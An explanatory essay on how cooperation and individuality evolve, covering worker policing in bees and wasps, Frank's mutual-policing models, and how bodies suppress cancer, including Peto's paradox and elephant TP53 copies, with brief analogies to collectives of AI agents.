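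If the two groups in the example kept growing without mixing or founding new ones, the cooperators' overall share would peak at about 65% after three generations and then fall towards zero. It would fall because nearly everyone would by then live in the group that began with 8 cooperators, where defectors would be gaining. For cooperation to last, something must keep producing groups that differ, such as a bottleneck in which each new group starts from one cell.

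The worked example measures a group's success by how many members it produces, but one can also count the new groups it produces, as a beekeeper counts swarms. Szathmáry's example is an early cell containing several kinds of gene that need one another. Some genes copy themselves faster than others, which upsets the balance between them. When the cell divides, chance distributes the genes unevenly, so a few daughter cells get a better mix than their parent had, and those daughters divide sooner. Selection among cells can then preserve the slower genes if each cell contains few genes, has one parent and takes in no genes from outside.

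*Beyond formal equivalence* warns that the terms of the Price equation do not by themselves show the level at which selection acts. Suppose that a trait gives its bearer 3 offspring instead of 1 and has no effect on anyone else. If 8 members of one group and 2 of the other have the trait, the between-group term would be +0.18, even though group membership makes no difference to anyone's fitness. For such cases the paper recommends contextual analysis, which measures how much a group's composition affects its members' fitness after allowing for each member's own trait. That effect would be zero here and 3 in the example with cooperators.

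### What completes a transition

Cooperation can last a very long time without producing a new individual. One further change is that members lose the ability to reproduce alone. Mitochondria, which descend from a microbe that became part of the complex cell, can't multiply outside it, and the queens of the more complex termite societies can't raise young without workers. West and colleagues think such dependence usually results from extreme specialisation, though they found almost no research on why particular abilities disappear. Chance may be part of the reason in bacteria that live inside a host, because small asexual populations can lose useful genes by accident. The host may then evolve to supply what is missing.

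Members also take on different jobs, which helps if concentrating on a task brings accelerating returns or if two tasks interfere with each other. For example, in some photosynthetic bacteria, the oxygen from photosynthesis would destroy the enzyme that captures nitrogen, so their colonies do the two jobs in separate cells. *Evolutionary Connectionism* stresses that making members alike in their reproductive prospects is only half of a transition, because a group of cooperative members that all do the same thing has little to coordinate.

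In *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life*, Michod (2007) studied how reproduction became a specialised job in green algae. *Volvox carteri* is a sphere of about 2,000 small cells and at most 16 large ones. The small cells beat whip-like threads called flagella to keep the sphere from sinking, and the large cells reproduce. The small cells never divide, because a gene called *regA* stops them from growing. A single-celled relative has a similar gene. Michod and Aurora Nedelcu concluded that *Volvox*'s ancestor used such a gene to postpone reproduction in hard times, and that *Volvox* came to switch it on permanently in some cells.

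Kinship can't fully explain the sterile cells, since the smaller species in this family also grow from one cell but have none. Michod argues that reproduction is a greater burden on a large colony. The rigid cell wall prevents these cells from keeping their flagella working while they divide, and a bigger colony needs more swimming to stay afloat.

His account of what then happens to fitness is more controversial. Suppose a group of two cells has a fitness equal to the cells' average survival score multiplied by their average reproduction score. If returns accelerate, a cell that splits its effort equally might score 0.25 on both tasks, while a cell that puts all its effort into one scores 1 on that task and 0 on the other. Two generalists then make a group with fitness 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. Two specialists, one for each task, make a group with fitness 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, four times as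 much. Yet each specialist would have a fitness of zero alone, because one can't reproduce and the other can't survive. The group's fitness is therefore no longer the sum or average of its members' separate fitnesses. Michod describes this as a transfer of fitness from the cells to the group.

Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, reject the idea that fitness is transferred from cells to groups. They re-examined experiments on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in which groups seemed to become fitter as their cells became less fit. The experimenters had measured groups' success over a full group generation, but cells' success over only part of it. Bourrat and colleagues proved that if both measurements cover the same events and the mix of group sizes is stable, the two fitnesses must be equal. For example,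 if groups contain ten cells on average and the number of groups doubles, the number of cells doubles too.

This seems decisive against a literal transfer of fitness, but much of Michod's biology stands. The specialists would still do badly alone, and Bourrat and colleagues accept that comparisons with an imaginary solitary life help detect trade-offs. They suggest a different sign that a transition is under way, which is that the group escapes a trade-off that constrained its ancestors, as the nitrogen-capturing bacteria did. Their proof doesn't cover conflict, because the model contains no free-riders. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, still use the older wording, describing fitness as "exported" to the higher level.

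### Why most cooperative groups stop short

West and colleagues applied their two conditions to a range of groups, some of which fail only one of them.

| Group | Mutual dependence? | Negligible conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants, higher termites | Yes | Yes |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Slime moulds | No | No |
| Bean plants and their root bacteria | No | No |
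| Humans | No | No |

Social aphids show that a lack of conflict isn't enough to make a colony a single organism. The colony has soldiers, but the breeding females could still reproduce without them. In *Melipona* bees, by contrast, the members' interests conflict. A larva would pass on more of its genes as a queen than as a worker raising nieces and nephews, and between 5% and 14% of individuals try to become queens, far more than the colony can use.

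The way slime moulds form groups makes it harder for them to become parts of a larger organism. They live as single cells for many generations and gather into a body only in harsh conditions. These cells may be close relatives, but they aren't reliably a clone, and some strains contribute less than their share to the stalk that lifts the spores. Wilmsen and Kost describe a similar obstacle in films of bacteria, which break up and form again with new members. Because the members don't share a line of descent, selection can't act on the film as a whole.

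Suppressing defectors could in principle make up for low relatedness. The best example is policing by worker bees and wasps, although West and colleagues regard it as an exception that completed transitions already well advanced. The benefit tends to level off as suppression becomes more thorough, so evolution often stops at partial suppression. Bourke gives suppression a larger role. In his view, a colony that wastes less on conflict can grow, and a worker in a large colony has less chance of replacing the queen. This reduces conflict further and favours more specialised workers.

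*The geometry of evolutionary conflict* finds that conflict over a few traits can also damage traits over which nobody disagrees, because one mutation often affects several traits at once. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, for example, the queen and workers disagree on the ratio of sons to daughters, and this dispute could impair foraging and waste disposal, on which they agree. The damage stays confined to the disputed traits only if different genes control the others.

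Humans are a contested case. Szathmáry includes societies with language on his list of major transitions, citing large-scale cooperation among unrelated people and a new way to pass on information. West and colleagues leave them out because people can still reproduce outside their society and have plenty of conflict within it. The disagreement is more about whether a transition has to produce a new individual than about the facts.

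### How individuality is lost again

Dependence makes a completed transition hard to undo. Yeast cells that biologists bred to grow in clusters evolved an elongated shape that packs well but would be a handicap if they went back to living alone. Transitions can still be reversed, though. Some parasites have lost their mitochondria, and several lineages have lost the structures that once let them photosynthesise.

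Internal conflict can also break up an individual. In *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality*, Patten and his colleagues call this a "major reversion" and note that theorists have paid it little attention. They propose tracking it with two quantities: "fitness unity" measures how much harm internal conflict could do, and "trait unity" measures how far the parts differ over the best strategy. Separating them is sensible because the amount of disagreement between parts doesn't determine how much it could harm the whole.

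Transmissible cancers are the most dramatic cases of an animal's cells becoming Darwinian individuals again. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) describes them as cells that escape regulation and found lineages of their own. One such cancer spreads among Tasmanian devils. Its lineage continues although the animal it came from died long ago, and the devils themselves are still ordinary multicellular animals.

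A group may also lose its individuality because its surroundings change. Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, calls Michod's account "internalist" because it explains transitions by changes in the evolving units themselves. The microbial mats that Rainey describes get their individuality partly from their surroundings, since the spacing of the reeds keeps the mats apart. If the reeds disappeared before the cells had evolved their own way of forming separate groups, selection on whole mats would presumably stop.

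A transition to a larger organism can reverse without its members separating. Many plants carry mitochondrial genes that prevent them from making pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation only through the seed, so these genes benefit if the plant puts more resources into seeds, even when the genes in the nucleus would do better if it made both seeds and pollen. The plant stays intact and its parts still can't live alone, but it no longer behaves as a single agent in dividing resources between seeds and pollen. Patten and his colleagues think internal conflict could eventually turn whole organisms into compromises among competing "sub-agents".

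## Worker policing in insect colonies

A honeybee worker can't mate, but she has working ovaries. In bees, ants and wasps, an unfertilised egg develops into a male, so she can have sons without mating. She rarely succeeds while her colony has a queen, because other workers eat her eggs. Biologists call this worker policing. In some species, workers also attack nestmates whose ovaries have become active.

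A worker that lays eggs is defecting against the colony, since her sons take food and space that the queen's offspring could have used. Worker policing is the best-studied case of group members suppressing one another's defection without an outside authority, and biologists can calculate fairly precisely when a worker gains by policing.

### Brothers and nephews

Female bees have two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Males have only one copy, from their mother. A worker's relatedness to a male is the chance that one of her two copies, picked at random, is the same one he inherited.

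A worker passes one of her two copies of each gene to her son, so her relatedness to him is 1/2. Any copy she carries has a 1/2 chance of having come from the queen, and the queen had a 1/2 chance of giving that same copy to a son of her own. The worker's relatedness to her brothers is therefore 1/4.

Another worker's son has a copy picked at random from his mother, who is the first worker's sister. There is a 1/4 chance that both sisters' copies came from the queen, and those match half the time, which contributes 1/8. There is also a 1/4 chance that both came from fathers. A father has only one copy to give, so these match whenever the sisters have the same father. If the queen mated with $k$ males who fathered equal numbers of workers, that chance is $1/k$. The average relatedness to other workers' sons is then

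$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{4k}$

| Number of mates ($k$) | Own sons | Queen's sons | Other workers' sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Suppose that eating one worker-laid egg makes room for exactly one more son of the queen. If the queen mated once, a worker that eats the egg replaces a nephew with a brother, who is less closely related to her. If the queen mated with two males, the brother and the average nephew are equally related to the worker, and if she mated with ten, the brother is more closely related. On relatedness alone, selection therefore favours policing when the queen has more than two mates ($k > 2$).

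A worker is always most closely related to her own sons, so in a colony with ten fathers she would do best by laying eggs herself and destroying everyone else's. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, points out that such policing moves reproduction from the workers to the queen but does not necessarily make the colony more productive.

A queen's mates rarely father equal shares of the workers. *Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016) traces the argument to a 1984 paper by Starr, who replaced the number of mates with 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If three males father 80%, 10% and 10% of the workers, the queen effectively has about 1.5 mates, and relatedness doesn't favour policing.

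### What happens to worker-laid eggs

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so honeybees were a natural place to look for policing. In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher placed male eggs from workers and from queens in 20 colonies, over 24 trials, and counted how many were left. After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7%) remained, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%). The counts appear in the supplement to Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006).

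More than half of the queens' eggs had disappeared too, so some of the loss did not depend on who laid the egg. But a worker's egg was only about 1.5% as likely to survive as a queen's. Other trials, which lasted three days, gave a similar result: 3 of 161 worker-laid eggs survived, compared with 465 of 581 queen-laid eggs.

Undisturbed colonies fit this picture. Workers lay an estimated 7% of the male eggs in a honeybee colony with a queen, but genetic markers identified only 37 of 28,980 adult males as workers' sons. Few workers lay eggs at all, since only 0.07% of 10,634 dissected workers had active ovaries.

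Most workers might not try to lay eggs because they gain more by raising relatives, or because policing makes laying pointless. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tried to separate these explanations by comparing the honeybee with nine species of wasp. For each species, they estimated how closely related the workers were, what share of workers had active ovaries, and how effective policing was. An effectiveness of 90% means that a worker-laid egg was a tenth as likely to survive as a queen-laid egg. Half of the species are shown below.

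| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| *Vespula rufa* (a wasp) | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| *Polistes chinensis* (a paper wasp) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

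Across the ten species, fewer workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). More workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related (0.82), the opposite of what we would expect if kinship restrained them. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, fewer workers laid eggs when they were more closely related (−0.79). Wenseleers and Ratnieks concluded that high relatedness was probably necessary for workers to evolve at all, but that workers in present-day colonies refrain from laying mainly because of sanctions.

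This is good evidence for enforcement, though it comes from ten species, nine of them from one family of wasps. The measure of policing also includes eggs destroyed by queens, who do all of the policing in one species and some of it in five others.

A worker's surviving son is worth 0.5 to her in relatedness, but if policing cuts her egg's chance of survival to 1.5% of normal, laying it is worth less than 0.01. Over many generations, policing can remove the advantage of laying, and selection then favours workers that don't attempt it, whether or not they fear punishment. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) call this "reproductive acquiescence" in *When resistance is useless*.

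### Relatedness or efficiency?

The calculation with brothers and nephews predicts that workers' sons should be common where queens mate once and rare where they mate many times. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) tested this with genetic data from 16 species of ants, 20 of bees and 14 of wasps, allowing for similarities between closely related species. It found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those they produced less than 10% of the males.

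Hammond and Keller proposed that natural selection favors policing mainly because unchecked laying makes a colony less efficient. Laying workers spend time on eggs and on contests for dominance instead of finding food and tending the young. They may also produce more male larvae than the colony can feed, or replace the queen's female eggs with male ones. Any of these losses could favor policing even when a worker is more closely related to the eggs she destroys than to the queen's male eggs. In the European hornet, for example, queens usually mate once, but workers still police so thoroughly that the males are the queen's sons.

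They also suspected that the evidence was biased, because biologists had looked for policing, and therefore found it, mostly where relatedness theory predicted it. But their own analysis could have missed a moderate effect of relatedness. The parentage of males is also an indirect measure of policing, because a colony without workers' sons may have very effective policing or workers that never lay eggs.

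Wenseleers and Ratnieks answered with a larger comparison. It covered more than 100 species and found more policing and fewer workers' sons where workers were less closely related, according to *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction* (Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues, 2011). Olejarz and colleagues report that biologists had found policing in every species studied whose queens mate with several males, and in about 20% of those whose queens mate once.

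Supporters of the relatedness theory have explanations for that 20%. One is that policing makes the colony more efficient. Foster and Ratnieks (2001) propose another, a second conflict over the ratio of sons to daughters. When the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness is 0.75 to her sisters but only 0.25 to her brothers, so she may gain by destroying male eggs and leaving more food for females. Olejarz and colleagues object that supporters count an absence of policing under single mating as evidence for the theory but explain its presence in some other way, which makes the theory too easy to defend.

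Comparisons within one species avoid many of these difficulties, because the colonies differ less in other respects. In the Saxon wasp, some queens mate once and others several times. In 2000, Foster and Ratnieks reported from a study of nine colonies that workers police only when their queen has had several mates. Bonckaert and colleagues collected 23 nests in Denmark, 11 of which still had a queen, and found no such pattern. The share of males that were workers' sons depended instead on how far the nest had developed and where in it the males grew up. In one colony whose queen had mated once, none of the sampled males from large cells were workers' sons, but all of those from small cells were. A colony whose queen had nearly three effective mates gave almost exactly the same result. The workers' scents also varied too little with relatedness for workers to judge from them how often their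 queen had mated.

Policing can change as a colony grows. Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, studied a carpenter ant whose queens mate once, so relatedness within a colony stays the same. They gave worker-laid eggs to 15 colonies at different sizes. When the colonies had 60 to 80 workers, a median of 90% of the eggs survived for a day. When they had more than 1,000 workers, no eggs survived in any colony. They suggest that workers in a small colony have no reason to lay, because a colony that stops growing may die before it produces any males.

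Moore and Liebig also mention policing in an ant species whose colonies consist of clones. No worker has a genetic reason to prefer one egg to another, but the colony would still do badly if too many of its members laid eggs and too few looked after the young. Similarly, a thousand copies of one AI model might have exactly the same goal and still need a way to stop too many of them from doing the same job.

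Olejarz and colleagues show how relatedness and efficiency together affect whether policing spreads. A new gene for policing first appears in two kinds of colony. In one, the queen has a copy, and half of her workers inherit it. Some of her sons also have it, so destroying workers' sons helps the gene spread. In the other, one of the queen's $k$ mates had the gene, and a fraction $1/k$ of the workers inherit it. None of the queen's sons can have the gene, so policing destroys workers' sons, the only males that could carry it.

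Let $p_x$ be the share of males that are the queen's sons when a fraction $x$ of workers police, and let $e_x$ be the colony's output relative to a colony with no police. If workers with one copy of the gene police fully, the gene spreads when

$\frac{p_{1/k}+p_{1/2}}{2}\,e_{1/k}\,e_{1/2} > 2 - e_{1/2} - (1-p_{1/k})\,e_{1/k}$

If policing has no effect on output, every $e$ is 1 and the condition reduces to $p_{1/2} > p_{1/k}$. Because more police means more sons of the queen, it holds only when $k$ is greater than 2, as before.

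Small effects on colony output can outweigh the effect of relatedness on whether policing evolves. Suppose the queen mated once, and that 90% of males are her sons when half the workers police and 95% when all of them do. Relatedness alone would select against policing, but a gene for policing spreads if policing raises output by just 1%. Now suppose she mated ten times, and that 70% of males are her sons when a tenth of the workers police and 90% when half do. Relatedness alone would favour policing, but a 4% loss of output is enough to stop the gene from spreading.

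These figures are invented, and biologists have few reliable measurements of the real effect on output. Relatedness seems to influence which species have worker policing, but it doesn't seem to predict very well what any particular species will do.

### Policing among strangers

Honeybee workers can favour their queen's sons, but many groups have no equivalent of a queen, and their members may not even belong to one species. In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, Frank (1995) asked how such groups could suppress competition between their members. His example was the first cells, in which parasitic genes could have used what the other genes made while contributing nothing.

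The derivation is clearest in Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*. Each member has a competitiveness $z$, and $\bar{z}$ is the average in its group. A member's share of the group's resources depends on how competitive it is compared with the others, but competition wastes resources, so the group's output is only $1-\bar{z}$. The member's fitness is

$w = \frac{z}{\bar{z}}\,(1-\bar{z})$

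Relatedness, $r$, here means how strongly a member's trait predicts the average trait of its group, counting the member itself. In a group of $N$ strangers, $r$ is $1/N$, because each member's trait makes up that fraction of the average.

If a member becomes 1% more competitive, its group's average competitiveness rises by $r$%, so the member's share grows by about $(1-r)$%. The group's output falls by about $rz/(1-z)$%. The gain and the loss balance at $z = 1-r$, where competitiveness settles. This is zero in a group of clones and 0.9 in a group of ten strangers, which then produces a tenth of the output it could have had.

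Frank then lets members pay for policing. A member that puts effort $a$ into policing pays a cost $ca$, and the group's average effort, $\bar{a}$, is the fraction of competition that policing prevents. Members divide that fraction of the resources equally and compete for the rest:

$w = \left[\bar{a} - ca + (1-\bar{a})\frac{z}{\bar{z}}\right]\left[1-(1-\bar{a})\bar{z}\right]$

Consider a rare member that polices in a population where nobody else does. Its group's average effort is $ra$, and its fitness works out as $r(1-ca)(1+(1-r)a)$. Without policing, everyone's fitness is $r$. For small efforts, the policing member does better when

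$r < 1-c$

For example, if the cost $c$ is 0.25 and the member's effort is 0.1, the results are:

| Relatedness | Competitiveness | Fitness without policing | Fitness of a rare policing member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.106 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.886 |

Policing is worthwhile in the first two cases but not in the third, because close relatives already restrain themselves and so have little to gain from policing. A group of ten strangers would have a relatedness of 0.1, so mutual policing could hold together a group with no kinship at all.

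That conclusion depends on how destructive competition is. In Frank's model, a thousand strangers without policing would waste 99.9% of their potential output, so almost any reduction in that waste would justify the effort of policing. If they wasted only a little, they would have less reason to police one another.

Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, rebuilt the model with explicit genes and families. Their results make the role of low relatedness less paradoxical. For a given amount of competition, higher relatedness strengthens selection for policing, as it does for any other behaviour that helps the group but reduces the helper's own fitness. Low relatedness favours policing indirectly, by allowing more competition for the police to prevent. They also found that the outcome Frank predicted could take far too long to reach. The time grows with the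 square of the inverse of the mutation rate, so a rate of one in a million would mean roughly a trillion generations. Meanwhile, police can coexist indefinitely with "civilians" that benefit from policing without contributing to it.

Members need not share the work of policing equally. In Frank's model, when policing takes 0.1 units of resources per unit of effort, members with 7.5% more resources than average can end up doing all of it and members with 7.5% less can end up doing none. Everyone then has the same fitness, because the stronger members use their whole advantage on policing.

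Some groups don't need policing because their members have no way to compete with one another. In most animals and plants, each chromosome in a pair has an equal chance of getting into an egg or sperm. Frank's 2003 paper treats this random allocation as a way of repressing competition, since a chromosome that can't improve its own odds can leave more copies only if the whole organism has more offspring.

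If these results carry over to AI, a collective could become unified even if its agents came from rival developers and had nothing in common. But the agents would need a substitute for natural selection, such as training or copying that rewards them when their group does well.

### How policing fails

To police reproduction, workers have to distinguish the queen's eggs from those laid by other workers. In the carpenter ant, an established queen's eggs have a coating of waxy chemicals that workers' eggs lack. Moore and Liebig describe an experiment in which worker-laid eggs survived more often when coated with the queen's chemicals. A few honeybee workers, called "anarchic", develop active ovaries even though the queen is present, and their eggs resemble hers closely enough to escape removal. These workers gain at their colony's expense, so the two terms of the Price equation have opposite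 signs.

Workers that police may also be competing to reproduce. A worker's relatedness to her own sons is 0.5, and to other workers' sons it is at most 0.375, so she gains by replacing another worker's egg with her own however many times the queen has mated. Biologists call this selfish or corrupt policing, and some think that honeybee policing evolved from it. Today, so few honeybee workers have active ovaries that nearly all the egg-eaters must be workers that lay no eggs themselves. In other species, a worker that eats eggs may be making room for her own, and an observer couldn't tell from the egg-eating alone whether she was.

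Even honest police destroy eggs that could have become adult males and spend energy they could have used to maintain the nest. They also make mistakes. A young carpenter ant queen's eggs lack the chemicals that mark an established queen's eggs, and workers from large colonies destroy them as often as they destroy workers' eggs. If her own workers applied the same standard, they would eat the brood that the colony needs in order to grow. Moore and Liebig think this may be another reason small colonies tolerate every egg.

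## How bodies suppress cancer

The cells of a body should have less conflict than the workers in a honeybee colony, because they all descend from one fertilised egg. But cells copy their genes every time they divide, and they make mistakes. Suppose an embryo has reached 1,024 cells after ten rounds of division, and a mutation then makes one cell divide 50% faster than the others. While the others go through 20 more rounds, its descendants go through 30 and come to make up about half of the body's two billion cells.

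A cancer is a line of cells that has escaped the normal limits on growth and invaded the tissue around it. Selection inside the body favours mutations that help cells escape those limits, even if the resulting cancer kills the animal. In a body as large as ours, some cells are almost certain to acquire such mutations, so survival depends on keeping those cells from multiplying.

### Defection by a line of cells

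Cells can conflict even in a near-perfect clone. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, explain that the relevant relatedness for a trait is at the gene that controls it. A new mutation is present in one cell and absent from its neighbours, so the cells' relatedness at that gene is zero, even if the rest of their DNA is identical.

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) divides cooperation among a body's cells into five forms and describes how cancer cells defect from each.

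| Form of cooperation | Normal cells | Cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in dividing | Divide when the tissue needs new cells | Keep dividing |
| Controlled death | Destroy themselves when damaged or no longer needed | Survive |
| Division of labour | Specialise | Stay unspecialised or lose their specialisation |
| Sharing of resources | Live on what the shared transport system delivers | Take more, for example by making new blood vessels grow towards them |
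| Upkeep of the surroundings | Maintain the protein scaffold between cells | Break it down, which lets them invade |

Aktipis and colleagues looked for these failures in every branch of life that has evolved complex bodies, including plants, fungi and seaweeds. In every branch they found cells that failed to specialise, as in the broad crests that grow on some cacti and in mushrooms with gills on top of the cap. Yet the standard list of cancer's hallmarks did not include this failure at the time.

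Howe and colleagues doubt that cancer cells are cheats in the same sense as egg-laying workers. A worker's son can carry her genes into future colonies, but a cancer normally dies with its host. Selection among tumour cells therefore starts again in each patient, and conditions inside a tumour change too fast for selection to favour the same traits consistently. The body's defences, however, have improved over a great many generations. By this account, cancers arise wherever those defences are weakest. Cancers still count as defection in the sense used here, because the cell line gains at the body's expense, but the body has a much greater advantage over them than a beehive has over its egg-laying workers.

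### The defences, from the egg onwards

Richard Michod and Denis Roze call the evolution of such defences "conflict mediation". *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity* (2001) defines it as the evolution of genes that increase cooperation by changing how a group of cells forms or develops. Michod, Nedelcu and Roze (2003), in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality*, model a body that grows from one cooperative cell. At each division, a cooperative cell may mutate into a defector, which may divide faster. The fitness of the adult is

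$W = k(1+\beta f)$

where $k$ is its number of cells, $f$ is the share that cooperate and $\beta$ is the benefit of cooperation. A second gene then changes one of the conditions, and the model shows whether that gene spreads. It might reduce the advantage of defecting, slow the growth of mutant cells or set some cells aside for reproduction. In other words, a defence can take away the gain from defecting, the defector itself or the opportunity to defect.

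A body begins as a single cell, so it starts with no differences for selection to act on and no opportunity for cells to defect. Over generations, this bottleneck also removes the benefit of defecting. A defector that founds a new body fills it with defectors, which have no cooperators to exploit, and the body does badly. Slime moulds form when separate cells gather, so their cells can differ from the start. Howe and colleagues describe experiments that forced selection to act within these groups, and strains that contributed less to the stalk became more common. Selection between groups normally eliminates such strains.

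**Setting reproductive cells apart.** In the laboratory worm *C. elegans*, the future egg and sperm cells are already distinct after four rounds of division. If an experimenter removes their precursors from an eight-cell embryo, the worm develops normally but has no eggs or sperm. Once the reproductive cells are separate, a mutation in any other cell cannot pass to the next generation. Reproductive cells can also divide less often, which gives mutations fewer chances to occur. If the risk of mutation is one in a million per division, the total risk is about 10 in a million after 10 divisions and 30 in a million after 30.

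Separating reproductive cells early prevents body cells from passing a defection on, but it doesn't protect the present body, since a mutant skin cell can still kill it. Early separation also has a disadvantage. If a body sets aside one of its first two cells, the loss might be only the reproductive cells that this cell produces, which can be few, or it might be the body cells it would otherwise have produced, which is half the body. Michod and colleagues found that whether early separation is advantageous depends on which of these losses applies.

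**Limits on division.** Most cells in an adult rarely divide, and several overlapping checks stop or kill a cell that starts to multiply abnormally. Telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, also limit division because they shorten each time a cell divides, until it can no longer do so. A mutant with 20 divisions left can have at most about a million descendants, enough for a tumour roughly a millimetre across. This limit reduces what a cell can gain by defecting. An enzyme called telomerase can rebuild the caps, and *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro et al., 2025) notes that rodent species heavier than 10 kg repress it in their body cells. Most human cancers reactivate telomerase.

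Limits on cell division can be too strict. Michod and colleagues think that the permanent block on division in the small cells of *Volvox* settled the conflict over reproduction but restricted how the alga could later evolve. Even this block fails in some mutants, whose small cells grow and turn into reproductive ones.

**Cell suicide.** A cell with badly damaged DNA can take itself apart in an orderly process called apoptosis, which removes a potential defector before it multiplies. The protein p53, made by the gene *TP53*, responds to damage by halting division or starting apoptosis. This defence can fail because the damaged cell has to carry it out. About half of human cancers have a mutation in *TP53*.

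**Tissue structure.** In the lining of the gut, stem cells sit at the bottom of tiny pits and produce cells that move upwards and fall off within days. A mutation in one of the moving cells is usually lost with it. Nearly all cells except the stem cells therefore have no opportunity to defect, and each pit has room for only a few stem cells. In plants, stiff walls hold cells in place. Some biologists think this is why plant tumours seldom spread, although Aktipis and colleagues cite reports of plant tumours that reappeared at a second site.

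**Immune removal.** Immune cells kill some of the abnormal cells that remain. Like worker policing, this removes defectors, and it can work even when a mutant cell has lost its own safeguards. But immune cells respond mainly to molecules on a cell's surface, so they may have little to detect when a mutation only speeds up division.

### Why elephants don't all die of cancer

These defences have to work much better in a large animal than in a small one. If each cell has the same chance $p$ of becoming malignant, an animal with $C$ cells gets cancer with probability

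$1-(1-p)^C$

If every cell has the same risk of becoming cancerous, animals with more cells should get more cancer. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, gives the example of a one-in-a-million risk per cell. An animal with 10,000 cells would then have a 1% chance of cancer, rising to 63% with a million cells and 95% with three million. But humans don't get vastly more cancer than mice, even though they have about 1,000 times as many cells and live about 30 times as long. This is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who pointed it out in 1977.

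Within a species, larger individuals tend to get more cancer. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* notes that larger dog breeds have higher rates of death from cancer, and that taller people have higher rates of cancer. The puzzle is why cancer rates differ so little between large and small species.

The evidence comes mostly from zoos. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) used 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species. In half of the species, fewer than about 3.2% of the animals examined had malignant tumours, according to the American Association for Cancer Research. Malignancy increased with body mass, but only after the researchers adjusted for gestation length.

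Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed 263 species and found more malignant tumours in larger ones, among amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They declared the paradox false. Simons replied that the increase was only from about 2.5% to 7%, over a roughly 3,000-fold range of body mass. If 2.5% of a small species got cancer and all cells carried the same risk, a species with just 100 times as many cells would have a rate of 92%. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Paradoxical indeed*. It seems right, because Peto's puzzle was why cancer increases so little with size, and finding a small increase does not resolve it.

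Butler and colleagues also offered a solution. Birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly had less cancer than their present size would predict. The Asian elephant, for example, had about the rate expected of an animal a tenth its size, such as a tiger. This would make sense if better defences evolved along with larger bodies. But their measure counts shrinking as well as growing, and a species that has recently shrunk might have kept its ancestors' defences. Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, also object to the statistics. In Butler's model, a change in body size adds the same number of tumours whether pathologists examined 20 animals of a species or 200. When Compton and colleagues used a different model, the link between malignancy and changes in size disappeared.

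Dujon and colleagues reanalysed seven datasets and did not take a side. They found that larger mammal species had slightly more malignant tumours but slightly fewer deaths from cancer. Many species had only about 40 post-mortems, and zoo animals eat and live differently from wild ones. They still expect better data to show less cancer in large species than their cell numbers predict.

A lower mutation rate may be part of the explanation. *From mice to humans*, a review of research on the gut, describes a comparison of 16 mammals in which gut cells of long-lived species gained fewer mutations each year. By the end of life, the totals were similar across species. That helps explain how an animal can live long without getting cancer, but an elephant still has far more cells that could become cancerous than a mouse does.

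### The elephant's extra genes

The elephant genome has 20 copies of *TP53*, and the human genome has one. Nineteen of the elephant's copies are retrogenes, which arise when a cell turns a gene's RNA message back into DNA and inserts it elsewhere in the genome. *TP53 copy number expansion is associated with the evolution of increased body* reports that the copies multiplied as the elephant's ancestors were becoming very large, and suggests that they helped make such large bodies possible. Elephant cells undergo apoptosis (cell suicide) at lower levels of DNA damage than the cells of other mammals. *How elephants beat cancer* reports that elephant cells needed the extra copies for this stronger response, and that adding the copies to mouse cells made them more sensitive to damage.

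Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, disputes the evolutionary part of this account. The original retrogene had shrunk from 390 amino acids to 157 before it began to multiply, and fourteen of the nineteen copies now have 88 or fewer. Nunney found no convincing sign of selection on those 88 amino acids, and the number of copies fits a model in which they spread by chance.

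*Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* found that one of the short copies can still trigger cell suicide without switching other genes on. The copies could have spread by chance and turned out to be useful later, so their number is poor evidence that selection against cancer produced them.

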